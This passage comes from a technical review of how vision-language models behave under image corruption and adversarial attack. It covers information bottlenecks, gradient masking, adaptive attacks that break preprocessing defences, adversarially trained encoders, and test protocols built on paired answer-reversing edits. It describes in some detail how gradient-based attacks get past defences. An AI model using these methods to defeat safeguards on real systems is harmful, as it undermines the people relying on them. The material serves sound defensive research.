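degradation ≤ Ĥ · ( √JS(Zᵥ) + √JS(Zₜ) + √Δ ) + E

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It compares the features of clean and shifted inputs, first for the visual tokens and then for the text. Δ measures how much the inputs that produce the same features still differ. Ĥ depends on how varied the responses can be, and E compares the variety of the model's responses with that of the reference responses.

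Vittle pulls all features towards one reference distribution, which should shrink the two JS terms. In the experiments, the average divergence between clean and perturbed features fell from 0.068 to 0.047. But Oh and colleagues leave Δ out of their argument, because the model's response depends only on the features. If the same encoder processes both kinds of input, any difference it removes from the features reappears in Δ, so the full bound need not fall. Features that never change would make both JS terms zero and Δ as large as possible.

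The experiments used 30 distribution shifts. Three are sets of unusual user queries, and the other 27 are perturbed versions of one set of open-ended questions, nine with altered images, nine with altered text and nine with both. GPT-4o scored the replies. In the table, the reference distribution is either fixed or learned during training.

| Training | Clean | Image perturbed | Text perturbed | Both perturbed |
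|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.8 | 73.4 | 72.2 | 62.3 |
| Weight decay | 74.1 | 72.1 | 73.0 | 59.5 |
| Vittle, learned reference | 76.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 62.7 |
| Vittle, fixed reference | 76.1 | 74.2 | 74.1 | 64.4 |

With the fixed reference, Vittle shrinks the drop on perturbed images from 4.4 points to 1.9. Of that 2.5-point improvement, 1.7 points come from a lower clean score and only 0.8 from better answers on perturbed images. The gains for perturbed text and for both together are more convincing, at about 2 points each. The drop can shrink even when answers on perturbed images get worse. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, cuts the drop to 2.0 points, nearly as far as Vittle does, but scores lower than standard training on those images.

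The learned reference helped more on the unusual queries, where it raised one score from 51.6 to 54.6 and another from 156.9 to 168.8, and left the third almost unchanged. Vittle also did better on nine corrupted versions of POPE. This is good evidence that it still uses the picture, because POPE asks about both present and absent objects. However, all 27 perturbations are meant to preserve the correct answer. The main experiments include no adaptive attacks and no edits that should change the answer.

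The third version puts the bottleneck on the connector, the layers that map visual features into the language model's input space. It aims to reduce hallucination, the description of objects that aren't in the picture. In a 2025 conference paper, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues retrained only the connector. Their method, AdaVIB, raises β for images whose average visual token strongly resembles a few words in the vocabulary, which they interpret as overconfidence.

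For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with an invented object was 47.8% originally, 26.7% after ordinary fine-tuning of the connector and 18.4% with AdaVIB. Much of the improvement comes from fine-tuning. Adding dropout, which randomly sets some numbers to zero during training, lowered the share to 22.7%, so simple noise gives about half of the bottleneck's additional reduction. The measure also doesn't penalise omissions, so a model can improve its score by naming fewer objects. On POPE, where omissions do count, accuracy was 1.4 to 2.0 points higher with AdaVIB than with ordinary fine-tuning.

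Bai and colleagues tested only unperturbed images. Their results suggest that a mild bottleneck can remove misleading detail, but the tests didn't measure robustness to corruption or attack, or whether the model's answer changes when the image does.

### Accuracy that a grey image should have destroyed

Tests on image classifiers show why the missing attacks matter. Earlier studies reported that information bottlenecks made classifiers much harder to attack without reducing clean accuracy, and in some cases harder to attack than adversarially trained classifiers. Korshunova and colleagues repeated such tests with stronger attacks.

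The first experiments used MNIST digits and a one-step attack. This attack computes the gradient, which measures how the model's loss changes as each pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, and then shifts every pixel once in the direction that increases the loss. The bottleneck classifiers kept far more accuracy than an ordinary network.

The bottleneck models scored above 10% against an attack with a budget of 0.5, which is too high to reflect their true robustness. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which is right about 10% of the time for ten digits. The attack had therefore missed images that would have lowered the models' scores further.

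The researchers then switched to an attack that takes 40 small steps, with a budget of 0.2, and ran it repeatedly from different random starting points. The model's accuracy fell to zero as they added restarts. The first attack had failed because its gradients didn't help it find inputs that the model would misclassify.

This is gradient masking, in which the shape of the loss surface keeps an attack from finding inputs that would fool the model. An attack that follows gradients changes the input in the direction that raises the loss. It can stall where the loss is flat or at a small local peak, even if a nearby input has a higher loss. Starting the attack from many points makes it more likely to find that input. A bottleneck can produce such a loss surface unintentionally. When Korshunova and colleagues plotted the loss around a test image, they found large flat areas, unlike the smooth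 slopes typical of adversarially trained models.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the evidence was mixed. When attacks began from a single starting point, even some networks with no defence scored better than the 45.8% published for an adversarially trained network. A stronger set of attacks reduced the undefended networks' scores to zero. The bottleneck models' scores under these attacks varied widely with the random numbers used to start training, and the best was 15.8%. Some bottleneck models may therefore have gained a little real robustness, but much less than the weaker test suggested.

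Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had found the same problem in seven of nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. They describe three ways a defence can spoil gradients: it can include an operation with no useful gradient, add randomness so that the gradient from one run is a poor guide to the next, or chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes.

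They also list warning signs that an attack isn't working properly. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step one, and an attacker who knows the model's weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't. A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and an unlimited one should always succeed. Random guessing within the budget shouldn't find a damaging image that the gradient attack missed. The above-chance score at a budget of 0.5 is a clear example of a faulty test, since a working attack would have reduced the score to chance or below.

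### Resizing, JPEG compression and discrete tokens

Some of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke discard information before the classifier runs. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the rounded values and occasionally makes them jump. The gradient through the rounding is therefore zero almost everywhere. A perturbation can still survive the compression, but an ordinary gradient-based attack can't use the gradient to find one that does.

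Athalye and colleagues ran the model with the real operation but computed gradients using a smooth approximation of it. For random operations, they averaged gradients over many draws. The table compares their attacks with the defenders' own.

| Step before the classifier | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
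| Strongest of several image transformations, a group that included JPEG compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Pixel colours converted to a discrete code | 50% | 0% |
| The same code, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training alone scored 47% at the same budget as the last row. Converting colours to a discrete code made the model less robust, apparently because the same broken gradients weakened both the training attacks and the test attacks.

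Resizing can still protect against damage that isn't designed to fool the model, such as the blur it removed in Vankadaru and DuTell's experiments.

Random noise is a more recent example of partial protection. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) added it to attacked images before giving them to an ordinary LLaVA. Performance rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, even when the attack averaged over many noisy copies. The noise also undid some of the damage, raising the cosine similarity between the attacked and clean features from 0.53 to 0.71. But the gain didn't hold against adaptive attackers who knew the whole system, and the paper recommends noise only as a practical defence against less informed ones.

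Discrete image tokenisers put a rounding step inside the model. They convert an image into entries from a fixed list of vectors, called a codebook, much as a text tokeniser converts a sentence into entries from a vocabulary. The encoder computes a vector for each position, and the tokeniser replaces it with the nearest entry. If the entries were the numbers 0 and 1, values of 0.3 and 0.45 would both become 0, while 0.55 would become 1.

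Rounding of this kind should absorb small changes to the vector, but the encoder runs before it and can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the vector. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) attacked the vectors before the rounding, as well as whole systems, using gradients that bypass it. At a budget of 2/255, the average accuracy of a classifier built on one tokeniser, UniTok, fell from 84.1% to zero. The score of a language model that uses UniTok fell from 66.9% to 10.0% on questions about images.

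The attacks also changed nearly all the tokens. In models built on another tokeniser, TiTok, even attacks that failed to change the final answer altered about 125 of the 128 tokens on average. Many of the new tokens presumably meant much the same as the old ones, but the rounding had absorbed almost none of the attacks' effect, and any stability in the answer arose later in the model.

### Encoders trained on attacked images

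Adversarial training addresses the gap in the bottleneck objective directly, because it includes perturbed images in the loss. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) adapted it to CLIP in a method called FARE, which needs no labels. In outline, training minimises the average over images of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖ψ_new(x + δ) − ψ_original(x)‖²

The inner step searches for the change δ, within the budget ε, that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output on the clean image. The outer step adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. An encoder that gives every image the same output would do badly, because the target differs from image to image. The information bottleneck penalises all information about the input, while this loss trains the encoder to ignore changes within ε and otherwise keep CLIP's features.

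*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) instead trained LLaVA with encoders that other researchers had already built. Those encoders had been trained on attacked images from the start, using web-scale collections of images and captions. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) compare a wider range of encoders. The table gives the average accuracy from that study on four sets of questions about images. The strong attack tries several correct answers as targets and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision.

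| Vision encoder | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 | Single attack, 8/255 | Strong attack, 8/255 | Clean, reading text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.6% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE | 48.5% | 30.9% | 25.9% | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 36.6% | 26.1% | 19.1% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| AdvXL-G, web data then ImageNet | 45.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, web data only | 51.9% | 43.0% | 32.5% | 25.9% | 39.0% |

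The best encoder in the table loses 2.7 points of clean accuracy but keeps about 26% accuracy under the strong attack, which reduces CLIP's accuracy to zero. CLIP's results show one of the warning signs, because doubling the budget of the single attack barely lowers its accuracy. The drop to zero under the strong attack shows that the single attack missed many damaging images.

These robust scores are still low in absolute terms. On VQA-v2 alone, the model with AdvXLCLIP-L scores 37.6% under the strong attack. In the token-compression experiments, LLaVA scored 44.3% on VQA-v2 without any image. The questions and scoring may differ, so the comparison is rough, but an image attacked at this strength seems no more useful to the model than no image.

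Adversarial training of the language model helps only if the encoder is already robust. When Malik, Naseer and Khan applied it to LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder, average clean accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5% and accuracy under the strong attack stayed at zero. With the robust encoder AdvXLCLIP-L, the same training raised accuracy under the strong attack from 25.9% to 30.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. One possible reason is that the encoder stayed fixed during this training. If its features change completely under attack, the language model can reduce its training loss only by relying on them less. The study didn't test this.

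Using two encoders together doesn't combine their strengths. *Robust-LLaVA* gave the language model features from two encoders at once. The scores below measure how closely the model's captions match human ones, and can exceed 100. Robust G and Robust H are two large adversarially trained encoders.

| Encoders | Clean | Single attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 126.5 | 12.4 |
| FARE | 117.9 | 61.1 |
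| Robust G | 110.4 | 93.2 |
| Robust G + CLIP | 125.9 | 18.1 |
| Robust G + FARE | 116.8 | 64.8 |
| Robust G + Robust H | 108.9 | 94.4 |

Each pair of encoders is about as robust as its less robust member. Adding CLIP restores almost all the performance on clean images but removes most of the protection against attacks. The language model learned from clean images, where CLIP's features are more informative, so it didn't learn to rely less on them when the two encoders' features conflict, and an attacker only needs to corrupt CLIP's features.

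Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied a loss like FARE's to discrete tokenisers, changing only the tokeniser's encoder. They varied the budget used in training, which shows where more invariance stops helping. These results are averages over three sets of questions about images, for the language model that uses UniTok.

| Budget in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Relative robustness |
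|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 6.4% | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 62.5% | 35.2% | 0.56 |
| 8/255 | 59.1% | 39.4% | 0.67 |
| 12/255 | 57.5% | 40.0% | 0.70 |
| 16/255 | 54.6% | 38.6% | 0.71 |

The first step brings a large, real gain. The last step makes the model worse on both clean and attacked images, yet relative robustness still rises. A developer who tuned the budget by relative robustness would therefore choose the wrong model.

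### When discarding information protects a model

Discarding information protects a model when two conditions are met. The perturbation must no longer change what reaches the part of the model that produces the answer, even if an attacker designed it to do so, and the information needed for the answer must survive. Adversarially trained encoders partly meet the first condition. How well they meet the second depends on what they were trained to keep.

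Bhagwatkar and colleagues adversarially trained the TiTok tokeniser together with a classifier for a ten-category subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on that task was 90.6% on clean images and 79.4% under attack. But when they used the same tokeniser for a retrieval task that combines images with text, clean accuracy fell from 71.8% to 15.2%. A tokeniser trained without labels, to preserve the original features, still scored 60.4%. The first tokeniser had kept the information that separates the ten categories and lost much of the rest. That compression would be sensible for a classifier, but a vision-language model has to answer questions that aren't known in advance.

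Large encoders show the same effect. The 2026 study includes two of the same size, both adversarially trained on captioned web images. One was then adversarially trained further to classify ImageNet photographs. This further training cut clean accuracy on questions about text in images from 42.3% to 21.0%. It didn't improve robustness either, as accuracy under the strong attack fell from 17.8% to 8.1%. ImageNet labels are names of objects, which small print in an image rarely helps to predict.

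Some loss of detail is unavoidable, because an encoder that ignores every change within a budget must also ignore any real detail that such a change can erase. With a budget of 4 steps on the 0–255 scale, an attacker can erase a mark that is 8 steps darker than its background by brightening the mark by 4 and darkening the background by 4. A perfectly robust encoder would then have to give the marked sticker and the blank one the same features. This is a mild case of the excessive invariance described earlier, and it would matter most in pictures where all the detail is faint.

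The corruption results in *Robust-LLaVA* fit this explanation, though the paper didn't test it. As contrast loss went from the mildest to the most severe level, caption scores fell by 31% with CLIP, 94% with FARE and 96% with Robust G. In fog they fell by 14%, 84% and 57%. Under JPEG compression, which mostly disturbs fine detail, CLIP lost the most, falling by 11% compared with 8% for FARE and 2% for Robust G. Robust G held up better than CLIP on only five of the 15 corruptions, so training against small attacks made the model more sensitive to several kinds of ordinary damage.

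## Which tests can tell robustness from insensitivity?

The most direct test pairs each harmless change to an image with an edit that should change the correct answer. A robust model keeps its answer after the harmless change and gives the new correct answer after the edit, while an insensitive model gives the old answer both times. Other tests can help determine where in the model the evidence was lost and whether a deliberate attack would succeed, which paired edits leave open.

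### Choosing questions that respond to corruption

Many benchmark questions can't show how well a model copes with corruption, because every model gives the same answer however damaged the picture is. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, built a test collection, BENCH-C, that leaves such questions out. They gathered 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks and applied 19 corruptions at five severities. Three small models answered every version. For each corruption, the researchers measured how much a model's five answers varied:

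G = K/(K − 1) · (1 − Σ πₖ²)

K is the number of options, and πₖ is the share of the five answers that went to option k. Five identical answers give G = 0. With four options, three answers of "yellow" and two of "green" give G = 4/3 × (1 − 0.36 − 0.16) = 0.64.

All three models showed some variation on 1,750 questions. Sui and colleagues ranked these by their average variation and by how much they differed from questions already chosen, and kept the 849 with above-average scores. Maps, charts and web pages became more common in the selection, and questions about the general content of a scene became rarer. They then tested 13 other models on 80,655 corrupted images.

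The selection can miss cases where corruption changes the answer, because G compares the corrupted versions only with each other. If the mildest blur changes "yellow" to "green" and the answer stays "green" at all five severities, G is zero.

A more obvious objection is that choosing fragile questions exaggerates the damage. Accuracy on BENCH-C fell by 7.2 points on average, but if the other 3,151 questions lost nothing, the drop over all 4,000 would be 1.5 points. Sui and colleagues accept this and present BENCH-C as a way to compare kinds of failure, not to estimate how common failure is. A tester who needs a realistic failure rate should therefore add a random sample of questions. The selection also depends somewhat on the choice of small models. When the researchers left out one of the three small models and repeated the selection, between 641 and 690 of the 849 questions remained.

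### An unchanged answer that has lost support

BENCH-C also measures changes that accuracy misses. For each question, the researchers convert the model's scores for the options into probabilities p and compute two quantities, before and after corruption:

S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ / log K

C = |correct − max pₖ|

S is the normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. In C, "correct" is 1 if the model's favoured option is right and 0 if it is wrong. C is therefore small for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The entropy shift ΔS and the confidence-correctness shift ΔC are the corrupted values minus the clean ones. The combined score, called the Robustness Alignment Score (RAS), is

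RAS = −ΔC − [ΔC]₊ · [−ΔS]₊ − [ΔS]₊ · [−ΔC]₊

where [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term adds a penalty when the match between confidence and correctness worsens while the model becomes more decisive. The third reduces the credit for a better match when the model becomes less decisive.

Suppose a model gives yellow, green, red and brown probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 for a clear photograph of yellow bananas. With speckle, they become 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The answer is still "yellow", so accuracy doesn't change, but S rises from 0.12 to 0.92 and C rises from 0.03 to 0.60, which gives a RAS of −0.57. If speckle instead moved the probabilities from the second set to the first, and the most probable colour were wrong both times, ΔC would again be 0.57, but the model would have given a wrong answer more probability. The penalty would lower the RAS to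 −1.03.

The table shows the average results for the 13 models.

| Clean answer → corrupted answer | Share of cases | Average ΔC | Average RAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 39.9% | 0.019 | −0.019 |
| Right → wrong | 12.0% | 0.679 | −0.709 |
| Wrong → right | 4.8% | −0.516 | 0.462 |
| Wrong → wrong | 43.2% | −0.006 | −0.021 |

Answers that stayed right lost only 1.9 percentage points of confidence on average. A single answer can lose much more and still be right, as in the example, but most of the damage here also shows up in accuracy. Ranking the models by RAS instead of accuracy drop moves none of them by more than two places.

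RAS has the same weakness as the accuracy drop. If a model ignores the picture, its probabilities never change, so its RAS is exactly zero. All 13 real models scored between −0.049 and −0.118, so a model that ignored every image would rank first. The score can also fall when a model is sensibly cautious, since a good observer should be less certain of a colour seen through heavy speckle.

### When a worse picture gives a better score

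Corrupting images sometimes raises a model's accuracy. Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested three open models with noise, two kinds of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of math problems with pictures, LLaVA-1.5 scored 23.3% on clean images and between 24.1% and 24.8% on the corrupted versions. LLaVA-1.6 rose from 26.5% to 30.7% with fog but lost about one percentage point with each kind of blur. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6% on clean images, and no corruption raised its score. On the text-reading questions of TextVQA, every corruption lowered the accuracy of all three models.

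Xing and colleagues suggest that corruption can remove distracting detail. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, they found that LLaVA-1.5's attention generally became more concentrated on a few parts of the image as corruption grew stronger. But more concentrated attention didn't reliably go with better answers. On the ScienceQA questions that include images, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy rose slightly with noise and blur and fell with snow and fog.

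Chance is a simpler explanation for the smaller gains. On a test of 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 23% has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. The five corrupted scores are also compared with the same clean score, so if that score is low by chance, all five corruptions appear to improve accuracy. Chance is less likely to explain LLaVA-1.6's gain of 4.2 points in fog.

Saxena and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with ten options. The model's accuracy rose by about half a point on average across 133 corruption settings, or two to three of the 532 questions. It scored only 7.1 points higher with the pictures than without them, so it had little accuracy to lose when they were corrupted. The researchers warn that gains below half a point may be noise.

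A real gain in accuracy can still hide damage, such as lower confidence in correct answers. Suppose a model answers 120 of 200 questions correctly on clear photographs. Mild blur makes 8 of these answers wrong and 12 others right, so accuracy rises by 2 points. But the model's confidence in the 112 answers that stay right falls from 0.90 to 0.75, which alone lowers the average RAS by 0.084.

Sui and colleagues report this combination for some mild corruptions. In five of their models, all 95 pairings of corruption and severity worsened the average RAS of originally right answers and improved that of originally wrong ones. Some of this is inevitable, because any change in correctness makes a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. Corruption that merely spreads the probabilities more evenly also improves the score of wrong answers, by making the model less sure of them. Stronger corruption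 increased both changes in RAS, which the researchers interpret as growing instability, not as better vision.

### Edits that should reverse the answer

None of these measures tests whether an answer changes when it should. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 27 classic visual illusions. In one, two circles of the same size look different because large circles surround one and small circles surround the other. Models often answer correctly that the two are the same size. The researchers edited the pictures so that the correct answer changed, for example by making the two circles different sizes, and made control versions without the misleading surroundings. A model earned credit for a picture only if it correctly answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

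| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, edited | Illusion, average | Control, original | Control, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 48.1% | 96.6% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% | 89.0% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 48.1% | 83.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 18.2% | 74.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same average, but GPT-5 nearly always failed when the edit reversed the answer, while Haiku did about equally well on both versions. These models date from 2025, so the results are better evidence of the test's value than of how current systems perform.

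To distinguish recalling a known illusion from seeing the picture poorly, the researchers divide a model's drop on illusions by its drop on controls. GPT-5's ratio is 87.3/44.3 = 1.97, which they interpret as memory overriding the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio is 0.13, because that model already fails on most of the edited controls. Memory can't fully explain GPT-5's errors, since it also failed on almost half of the edited controls. Its accuracy on them fell from about 70% to 25% as the edits became stronger, although stronger edits should be easier to see.

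Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge raised its accuracy on edited size illusions by 64 points and lowered it on the originals by 84. Sun, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model can see the difference once it stops relying on memory. But a model that switched its usual answer from "same" to "different" would produce the same pattern. Crediting a model only when it gets both the original and the edited version right would expose such a switch.

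Edited photographs give similar results. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, used 197 pairs of original and edited photographs in which the edit changes a count, for example by giving an ostrich a third leg. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered correctly for 138 of the originals but only 6 of the edited photographs. In 131 of those 138 cases, it gave the same answer after the edit.

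*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a larger benchmark with 1,469 edited images, including objects with missing parts, altered logos and brain scans that combine two imaging methods. GPT-5 scored 78.3% on the originals and 46.7% on the edited images, where 51.3% of its answers followed the usual expectation and only 2.0% were wrong in some other way, so the edits hadn't simply confused it. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 81.3% to 31.6%. However, the main prompts remind the model of the usual expectation before the question, which probably makes these failures more common than in ordinary use.

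Some benchmarks pair different photographs instead of editing one. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) uses 1,900 groups from NaturalBench, each with two images and two questions, and gives credit only if all four answers are right. The correct answer to each question differs between the two images, so a model that ignores the images and gives the same answer for both scores zero. Coin flips would get all four answers right in one group out of 16 on average. *Towards Annotation-Free Validation of MLLMs* (2026) applies the same design to questions from an existing dataset. *BLINK-Twice* (2025) instead uses GPT-4o to edit an image so that the correct answer reverses.

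### Making the two kinds of change comparable

A model may fail on an edited photograph because the photograph has visible flaws or looks artificial. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reduces this problem by using the image generator that made the edits to redraw the originals without changing the answer, so both pictures in a pair have similar traces of processing.

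Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, recommend a similar precaution outside vision. Their networks find the lowest-weight set of links that connects all the points in a graph, a task in which they can prove whether an edit changes the answer. Attaching extra points through a single link never changes the original part of the solution, but attaching them through two links can.

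After training, one of Dong and Qin's networks became steadier under harmless attachments, with almost no change in accuracy. Another became only slightly steadier and lost some of its response to meaningful attachments. Dong and Qin therefore advise testers to include meaningful edits that add material in the same way as the harmless ones. For the fruit bowl, a tester could repaint the bowl as the harmless edit and the bananas as the meaningful one.

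The comparison can also use how much the measurements change instead of whether answers are correct. *Evaluating Latent Knowledge Stability in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares harmless variants, such as rewordings and closer or more distant views of the same thing, with similar-looking inputs that call for different knowledge. The inputs that called for different knowledge changed the measurements more in all four models tested. This shows that the models are somewhat sensitive to meaning, but not that their new answers were correct.

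### What the other tests add

A test without the image shows how much the picture contributes to the score. Saxena and colleagues call this difference the visual gain and divide the accuracy drop by it:

relative corruption error = (clean − corrupted) / (clean − no image)

A ratio of 100% means that corruption has removed all the benefit of having a picture. On MMMU-Pro, the worst corruption lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy by 7.4 points and that of the larger Qwen3-VL-30B by about 14. The smaller model lost its entire visual gain of 7.1 points, while the larger model kept some of its 17-point gain, even though the smaller model looks more robust from the accuracy drops alone. The ratio becomes unreliable when the visual gain is close to zero, because a few questions can then change it greatly.

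Measurements at each stage can show where a model fails to respond. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read counts from each layer of the language model. In half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the usual count for an edited picture, a probe at an intermediate layer assigned the true count a probability above 50%.

They then ran the model on an original picture and replaced the internal state from which it produces its answer with the corresponding state from the edited picture. Although the edit had reached the language model, this replacement had little effect in the early and middle layers. At the last layer, it multiplied the odds of the new count against the old one by only about 1.35 on average.

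None of these tests shows whether the model would withstand an attack. Finding out requires an adaptive attack on the system people will use, including its resizing, token compression and defences.

### A combined protocol

A tester could combine the tests as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of questions from the intended use, and add a separate set that responds to corruption, like BENCH-C.
2. Record the model's answers with and without the picture.
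3. Use the same tool to make a harmless edit and an answer-reversing edit of each picture, and have people check the correct answers.
4. Corrupt the originals and the answer-reversing edits alike, to catch a model that falls back on its prior only when the picture is poor.
5. Report how often the model gets both members of a pair right, as well as its score on each.
6. If the weights are available, probe each stage and run an adaptive attack on the complete system.

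The results on harmless changes and meaningful edits then need to be read together:

| | Responsive to meaningful edits | Unresponsive to meaningful edits |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under harmless changes | Robust to the changes tested | Insensitive |
| Unstable under harmless changes | Uses the picture but is fragile | Unreliable, and its answers change for the wrong reasons |

A model counts as "responsive" only if it gives the new correct answer, because a model that guesses at random also changes its answers often. A model may be robust on colours and insensitive to small print, so the tester should fill in the table separately for each kind of question.

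The next table applies the protocol to two invented models and 200 invented pairs of pictures.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear originals | 80% | 80% |
| Speckled originals | 76% | 76% |
| Harmless edit | 79% | 79% |
| No picture | 30% | 74% |
| Answer-reversing edit, clear | 74% | 10% |
| Answer-reversing edit, speckled | 69% | 6% |
| Original and answer-reversing edit both right, clear | 62% | 8% |
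| Originals under adaptive attack | 32% | 73% |

An ordinary corruption test can't distinguish these models, because both lose 4 points and have a relative robustness of 0.95. But the picture adds 50 points to A's score and only 6 to B's, so speckle removes 8% of A's visual gain and 67% of B's. The edits confirm the difference, so A belongs in the "robust" cell for speckle and B is insensitive.

The attack lowers A's score almost to what it gets without an image, so A's robustness to speckle doesn't extend to attacks. B looks much stronger under attack only because it guesses answers from the question, and an attack on the image doesn't affect those guesses. Probes could then test whether the new answer can be read from B's visual tokens.

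With 200 questions, chance could explain the 4-point drop. Suppose 14 of A's answers became wrong under speckle and 6 became right. McNemar's test, which *Ask Twice, Look Twice* also uses, counts only the 20 answers whose correctness changed. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. The gap between A and B on the edited pictures is far too large for chance to explain.

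### When only the answers are available

Most of the protocol requires only the model's answers, so a company can test a closed model with corrupted images, paired edits and missing images, although it can't probe the model's stages or compute an attack from its gradients.

Asking the same question many times with random sampling turned on and counting the answers also gives an estimate of the probabilities. Sui and colleagues checked this method on Qwen3-VL-Plus, where they could also get the option scores directly. The average RAS was −0.036 from repeated answers and −0.037 from the scores. The averages are close, but the check covered only one model, one corruption type and 100 questions. Estimates for single questions are much rougher. If the true probability of "yellow" is 0.70, the standard error is 10 percentage points with 20 repetitions and still almost 5 with 100.

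Another test is to blur each picture gradually and count the answers that never change. Zhou and colleagues used seven levels of blur, the last of which makes outlines unrecognisable. LLaVA-1.6 kept 48.1% of its answers, compared with 32.2% and 28.7% for two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL. LLaVA's accuracy also fell least, by 12.4 points against 22.8 and 28.4. The researchers warn that such a small drop may reflect greater insensitivity.

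On RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%, while the answers that never changed were right 93.3% of the time. The two figures cover different groups of questions, so the 93.3% isn't evidence that the model withstood the blur. A model that says "no" whenever it can't make out the image would keep all its original "no" answers, most of which were right.

For models that explain their answers, *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) suggests more targeted edits. If the explanation for "ripe" is that the bananas are yellow, the tester changes their colour and checks whether the answer changes accordingly. This tests whether the stated reason affects the answer, but it can miss evidence that the model used and the explanation left out.

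### What the tests cost

| Test | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No image | Answers | One extra query per question |
| Gradual blur | Answers | Seven extra queries per question |
| Corruption | Answers | 80,655 queries per model for all of BENCH-C |
| Paired edits | Answers | Making the images and checking them |
| Loss of support | Option scores or repeated answers | No extra queries with scores; 20 repetitions would take BENCH-C to 1.6 million |
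| Stage measurements | Model weights | Storing features and training a probe for each stage |
| Adaptive attack | Weights and details of the whole system | Often hundreds of runs per image, plus expert time |

The number of queries grows quickly in large corruption tests. Saxena and colleagues ran 135 settings for each model and dataset. They used only a fifth of the questions to keep this manageable, but still needed about 189,000 queries per model over two datasets. The six tests of the invented models that need only the models' answers would take 1,200 queries per model.

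Paired edits cost more to prepare than to run, but *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) describes a cheap way to prepare them. A model picks a wrong option that one small edit could make true, then writes the instruction for that edit. The paper reports that 4,396 of 5,079 attempts succeeded, in about 17 hours and for about 643 yuan, or 0.15 yuan per successful edit.

Checking the results can take more effort, especially for the tasks where vision-language models most need testing. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, about 89% of the candidate images for colour questions were usable, but only 51% were usable for questions about the direction an object faces and 36% for counting. At 36%, 200 usable counting edits would require about 550 candidates. The paper suggests that image generators are also biased towards what is typical,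 which may explain the failures; for example, a generator asked for a three-legged ostrich may draw one with two legs.
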